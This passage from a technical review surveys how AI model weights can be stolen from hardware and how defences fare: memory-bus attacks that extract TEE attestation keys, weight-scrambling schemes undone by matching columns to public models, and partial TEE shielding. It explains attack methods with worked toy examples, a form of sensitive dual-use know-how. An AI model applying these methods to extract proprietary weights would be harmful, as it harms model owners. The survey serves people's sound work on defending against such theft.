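Constant-time arithmetic removes the leak by making every multiplication take as long as the slowest. AMX would then lose the time it saves on zeros, and multiplications with half the values at zero would take 17.5% longer. Dizani and colleagues suggest keeping the unit constantly active instead, because they could measure a significant timing difference only after it had been idle. This increases power use by 2.6% to 12.3% but doesn't slow the chip down. Random delays would slow the attack but not prevent it.

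### Attacks on the memory bus

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a device on the memory bus can defeat the TEEs of current servers. They built the device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. It sits between a memory module and its socket and records the encrypted traffic.

The attack works because Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory without a counter. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker can recognise repeats without decrypting anything. For example, a program that signs messages might store a table of eight numbers, then look up one for every three bits of its secret key. The attacker records the encrypted entries as the program writes them. If the program later reads an encrypted value that matches entry 5, the attacker learns that three bits of the key are 101.

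Chuang and colleagues extracted one of Intel's attestation keys this way from a fully updated machine. With it, they could sign reports stating that any computer was a protected one. They also passed off an attestation from another computer's Nvidia GPU as their own and ran programs with no protection. A model owner who trusted such reports would send the decryption key to the thief, who would get every weight exactly.

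Repeated encrypted values can also leak weights more directly. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from such patterns.

SGX's memory encryption on older PCs resisted this kind of attack because it changed with every write. Intel gave that up when it raised the amount of memory SGX can protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Counter mode in an accelerator also resists the attack if the counter changes with every write.

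Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks on the bus out of scope for their TEEs. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, AMD plans no firmware update, and Intel can't fix its encryption engine with one. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* (2026) still described new hardware as necessary. Until it arrives, model owners can limit themselves to machines in guarded data centres, or to particular CPUs they know are there. This helps a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, but not one that sells devices to customers who might attack them.

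Guarding the building doesn't stop every attack on attestation, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a software-only way to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for sending weights to customers' machines. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine passes attestation. A key server then checks that the signatures are valid, that the attestation report is recent and that the certificates have not been revoked. It releases the decryption key only to the approved software, and the model's owner can withdraw access later.

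The public demonstration doesn't show that this works on real chips. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the demonstration runs the key server and the customer's software in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers.

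OPAQUE acknowledges that, even on real hardware, the key server can't distinguish a protected chip's valid signature from one made by a thief with a stolen key. Withdrawing access after such a theft wouldn't help, because the thief could already have saved the decrypted weights.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid decryption altogether, because a chip can add and multiply encrypted numbers to get an encrypted result. A probe would find no readable weights anywhere, even in the MAC units. But each encrypted number contains random noise, which grows with every operation and eventually makes the result unreadable. To prevent this, the chip must regularly run a procedure called bootstrapping, which can take seconds to minutes and accounts for up to 95% of a deep network's running time, according to Lee and colleagues. Chrapek and colleagues put the total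 overhead at up to 10,000 times, so a one-millisecond answer would take ten seconds. Custom chips reduce this overhead, but they need large on-chip memories and expensive manufacturing. The answer also comes out encrypted, so an offline camera would have to store the decryption key, and a thief who extracted it could decrypt the weights too.

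## Protecting only part of the network

Masking, shuffling and isolation all add more overhead as they cover more of the network, so the most common way to reduce that overhead is to protect only part of the network. Suppose a layer accounts for 10% of inference time and masking makes it take five times as long. The masked layer then takes 50% of the original total and the rest still takes 90%, so inference takes 40% longer. Masking every layer would make it take 400% longer.

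The saving depends on the protected layer's share of the computation. In the small image network from the first section, the first layer performs 25,088 of the 25,408 MACs, so masking that layer alone would still make inference almost five times as long. In a deep convolutional network, the first layer performs only a small share of the MACs, which is why MACPruning could protect it with so little overhead.

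### The case for guarding the first layer

Attackers extract a network layer by layer. To test guesses about a weight in the second layer, they need that layer's inputs, which are the first layer's outputs. If they get the first layer wrong, their predictions for every later layer will be wrong too. Kurian and Aysu use this argument to justify applying their similarity training only to the first layer.

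The first layer is also the most exposed, because the attacker can choose its inputs directly. The attacks on the Jetson boards did not get past the second layer.

However, guarding the first layer is enough only if the attacker needs an exact copy of it, can't learn the second layer's inputs in any other way, and has no use for the later layers without it.

A thief can make a working copy without recovering the first layer exactly. Small errors in the weights tend to shrink as they pass through a network, so a slightly wrong first layer can still predict the second layer's inputs well enough for the attack to continue. The defence therefore has to leave the attacker with a badly wrong first layer. Query attacks tolerate less error, because they need very precise values to find the bends of deeper neurons.

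An attacker who can read activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, can recover the second layer's weights without knowing the first layer's. Suppose a second-layer neuron without a bias receives the inputs 1 and 1 and computes a sum of 5, then receives 2 and 1 and computes 8. Raising the first input by 1 raised the sum by 3, so the first weight is 3 and the second is 2. A neuron with 768 inputs takes 768 such readings. The same method reveals the first layer's weights if the attacker can read that layer's outputs, however well the chip hides the calculation that produces them.

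Shuffling the activations doesn't prevent this. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack on transformers, the type of network behind language models. The attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly. Random rounding errors change the activations slightly each time, which provides new equations. The activations still stay similar enough for the attacker to match them up and put them all in the same order. That order is unknown, and so is the order of the recovered weights, but the weights work because each layer's order matches the next.

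An attacker with a probe can exploit the boundary of the protected part in a similar way. A chip that masks only the first layer has to recombine the shares before the second layer. If the attacker sets every input except one to zero, they can apply CPA to the recombined value, w₁x₁ + b, just as they can to the finished sum of a shuffled neuron. Keeping the values masked for another layer or two would help, because an attacker can't easily isolate a single weight that deep in the network.

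### Replacing the missing layers

The later layers are very useful without the first. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on networks split between a TEE and a graphics card that the attacker can read. Designers split networks this way because TEEs on ordinary processors are slow. On a desktop computer, ResNet-18 classified about 8 images per second inside SGX and 289 on the graphics card.

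The attacker copies every weight outside the TEE, fills the gaps with layers from a public network of the same design, and trains the combined network on the victim's outputs for a set of images less than 1% the size of the victim's training set. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on five published schemes. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much of the arithmetic each scheme would have to move into the TEE before the exposed weights stopped helping the attacker, averaged over three networks and four datasets.

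| Inside the TEE | Accuracy of the copy | Arithmetic needed in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | – |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 82% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.9% | 95% |
| Largest 1% of the weights (Magnitude) | 89.9% | 91% |
| A random 20% of the layers (SOTER) | 92.6% | 95% |
| ReLUs, with scrambled weights outside (ShadowNet) | 91.6% | – |
| Separately trained parts (TEESlice) | 31.4% | 5% |
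| Everything | 19.9% | 100% |

Protecting the first four layers lowered the attacker's score by only two percentage points. The attacker in this experiment was given the other layers, whereas one with a probe would have to extract them first. The result still shows that the other layers are useful to an attacker who lacks the first one.

The 19.9% in the last row reflects the small number of queries. With far more answers to train on, copies of other CIFAR-10 classifiers have reached about 91%, so the low figure doesn't show that a fully shielded network is safe from copying. A TEE can only remove the advantage that exposed weights give.

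Attackers can also train substitutes for only the shielded layers. *TBNet* (2024) explains how this works against DarkneTZ, which passes values in and out of the TEE. The attacker records these values and trains new layers to produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

### Training the secret part separately

According to Zhang and colleagues, the weakness arises because the designers of the five schemes train the whole network on private data before deciding what to hide, so every exposed weight already reflects some of that data. Their own design, TEESlice, keeps a public network unchanged on the graphics card. The manufacturer trains small additional parts, called slices, that run in the TEE. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds. The training program repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as the network remains accurate.

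The TEE adds a random number, or pad, to each value before sending it to the graphics card, because the original values would reveal what the slices do. Suppose the value is 5, the public weight is 3, the pad is 90, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The graphics card receives 95 and returns 3 · 95 = 285, which is 83 modulo 101. The TEE has already calculated 3 · 90 = 270, which is 68 modulo 101, and subtracts 68 from 83 to get 15, the correct product.

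TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, on average 18 times as many as when the whole network ran in SGX. The ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 processed 64 per second, only about a fifth of its unprotected speed. The slices took 40% of the running time, transfers 36%, ReLUs and similar functions in the TEE 21%, and the graphics card only 3%.

These speeds exclude the time spent preparing the pads. Multiplying a pad by a layer's weights takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself, so the TEE or the manufacturer has to do it in advance. That suits a phone that recognises a few photographs a day. A camera that runs all the time would use up any stock of pads, and its TEE would then have to do the multiplications itself, slowly.

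Reusing pads would save this work but would reveal the differences between the hidden values, as it does with encrypted memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks a system that builds all its pads from a fixed set of noise vectors. The attacker recovers the secret order of the weights layer by layer until the whole model is usable.

Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy overall, but their ResNet-18 fell from 95.5% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.9% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100. The thief's 31.4% in the table is also well above the 19.9% for full shielding. But in a further test with up to 30,000 queries, copies of networks protected by TEESlice were no more accurate, within statistical error, than copies of fully shielded ones.

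TEESlice also depends on the TEE being secure, but Zhang and colleagues exclude side channels from their analysis. They assume the attacker owns the device, and an owner could attach instruments to it. Spielman and colleagues used a software attack to recover the first layer of a network inside SGX and, under certain conditions, some of the weights in deeper layers.

### Why a public original undoes the scrambling

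Other designers leave the private weights on the graphics card but scramble them. A layer's weights form a table, and the TEE can reorder the table's columns and multiply each column by a secret number. When the graphics card returns its results, the TEE divides them by the same numbers and puts them back in order, which takes far less work than the layer's multiplications.

This hides little if the network started as a public one. Most companies fine-tune a public model, meaning that they continue its training on their own data, because training from scratch is expensive. Suppose two columns of the public model are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 1) and (1, 2.1). The TEE swaps them, doubles one and halves the other, so the attacker sees (2, 4.2) and (1.55, 0.5). The second entry is 2.1 times the first in one column and 0.32 times in the other. In the public columns,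 it is 0.33 and 2 times the first, so the attacker can match each column to its public original. Shrinking (2, 4.2) to the length of (1, 2) gives (0.96, 2.02), which is close to the secret column (1, 2.1).

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how well columns keep their direction during fine-tuning, using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its original and 0.80 away from the next most similar column. Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches the columns, estimates their lengths and corrects the result with a little training. Against five scrambling schemes, the copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without the exposed weights, compared with 1.70 times when there was no scrambling.

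### Hiding the directions

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each column:

exposed column = p · (secret column) + q · v.

To remove the mask, the TEE only has to multiply the layer's input by v and subtract the right multiple of the result for each column. On a computer with SGX, running a model this way was about 2.8 times as fast as running it entirely in the TEE, and ArrowMatch did little better than an attack that didn't use the exposed weights.

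Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak by looking at all the columns together. Suppose v is (0, 0, 10) and a secret column is (1, 2.1, 0.5). With p = 2 and q = 3, the attacker sees (2, 4.2, 31), which points in a very different direction. But the first two entries still have a ratio of 1 to 2.1, so the attacker can ignore the third and match columns as before. In a real layer v affects every entry, but the columns vary much more along v than in any other direction, so the attacker can find the direction of v with a standard calculation, singular value decomposition. In three networks, the estimated direction was at most 0.032 degrees off.

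The attack needs only the public model and the scrambled weights, with no queries or training data. It takes about 12 seconds on BERT-base, a language model. The copies of three classifiers predicted the same class as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

Liu and colleagues point out a gap in the security argument for ArrowCloak. The argument, by Wang and colleagues, rewrites the problem of recovering the weights so that it resembles learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors, and the rewriting doesn't show this.

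Using more secret vectors makes the copy worse but gives the TEE more work. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base with a two-class task, where random guessing agrees with the original about half the time.

| Secret vectors | Label agreement of the copy | TEE arithmetic, relative to running the layers there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
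| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

By the time the mask works, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a graphics card.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this keeps happening. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but removing the mask would take as much computation as the original multiplication. Designers therefore choose masks with a simple structure, and attackers look for that structure. The paper shows that seven published schemes use only four operations: reordering columns, scaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a mask built from a few vectors. Six of the schemes use just one operation each, and ArrowCloak uses three. Even combining all four doesn't completely hide the columns' directions.

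Their attack, Collapse, works against several of these schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO. Xiong and colleagues (2025) had reported in *LoRO* that their masks gave a thief no advantage and made inference take only 1.49 times as long, compared with 112 times for a model run entirely in the TEE. Some schemes change their masks regularly so that an attacker can't collect data on any one mask. Collapse exploits these changes by comparing four differently masked versions of the same weights to separate the masks from what stays the same.

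Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger scheme that mixes columns with each other and disturbs the rows. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to that of copies made without the exposed weights, but they tested it only against the original Collapse and don't claim that it would withstand an adaptive attack. *Amulet* (2025) scrambles the whole model so that each inference uses the TEE only twice. It claims provable security, which others need to check carefully after ArrowCloak.

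### When only the fine-tuned part is secret

If most of the weights are public anyway, the manufacturer has much less to guard. A common way to fine-tune large models, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the public weights W₀ unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B and A, whose product is added to them:

W = W₀ + BA.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only A and B in the TEE, although they didn't test this. Masking A and B would also add little computation, since multiplying 0.4% of a layer's work by five adds less than 2% to the total.

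The chip still has to protect the values entering and leaving the secret part. Suppose a public weight is 3, the adaptation adds 0.2, and the input is 5. An attacker who reads the result, 16, can subtract the 15 that the public weight alone would give and divide the remainder by 5 to get 0.2. The device therefore needs pads or masks at this boundary too, and for a small adaptation they may require more resources than the secret arithmetic.

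Horvath and colleagues point out in their work on GPU emissions that a thief also has less to recover. BarraCUDA's calculations took six minutes per weight. At that rate, one graphics card would need 191 years for the whole layer but only nine months for the adaptation, not counting the time to record traces.

Merging BA into the public weights before shipping doesn't give the attacker many more numbers to recover, because the differences between the merged and public weights follow a simple pattern. Suppose A has one row and B has one column. If the first row of a two-by-two block of differences is 2 and 4, and the second row starts with 3, the last number must be 3 · 4 / 2 = 6. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, the attacker can in principle calculate all the differences after recovering about as many merged weights as A and B contain, although rounding in the stored weights makes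 this less exact.

An attacker using CPA can also use the public model to estimate each merged weight roughly, which shortens the list of candidates. However, the remaining candidates are close in value, which makes them the hardest to tell apart. The public model helps more with the inputs, because the attacker can run it to estimate the activations in every layer without extracting anything first. If fine-tuning has changed the activations only slightly, the attacker can start with a deep layer, and protecting the first layer no longer delays the rest of the attack.
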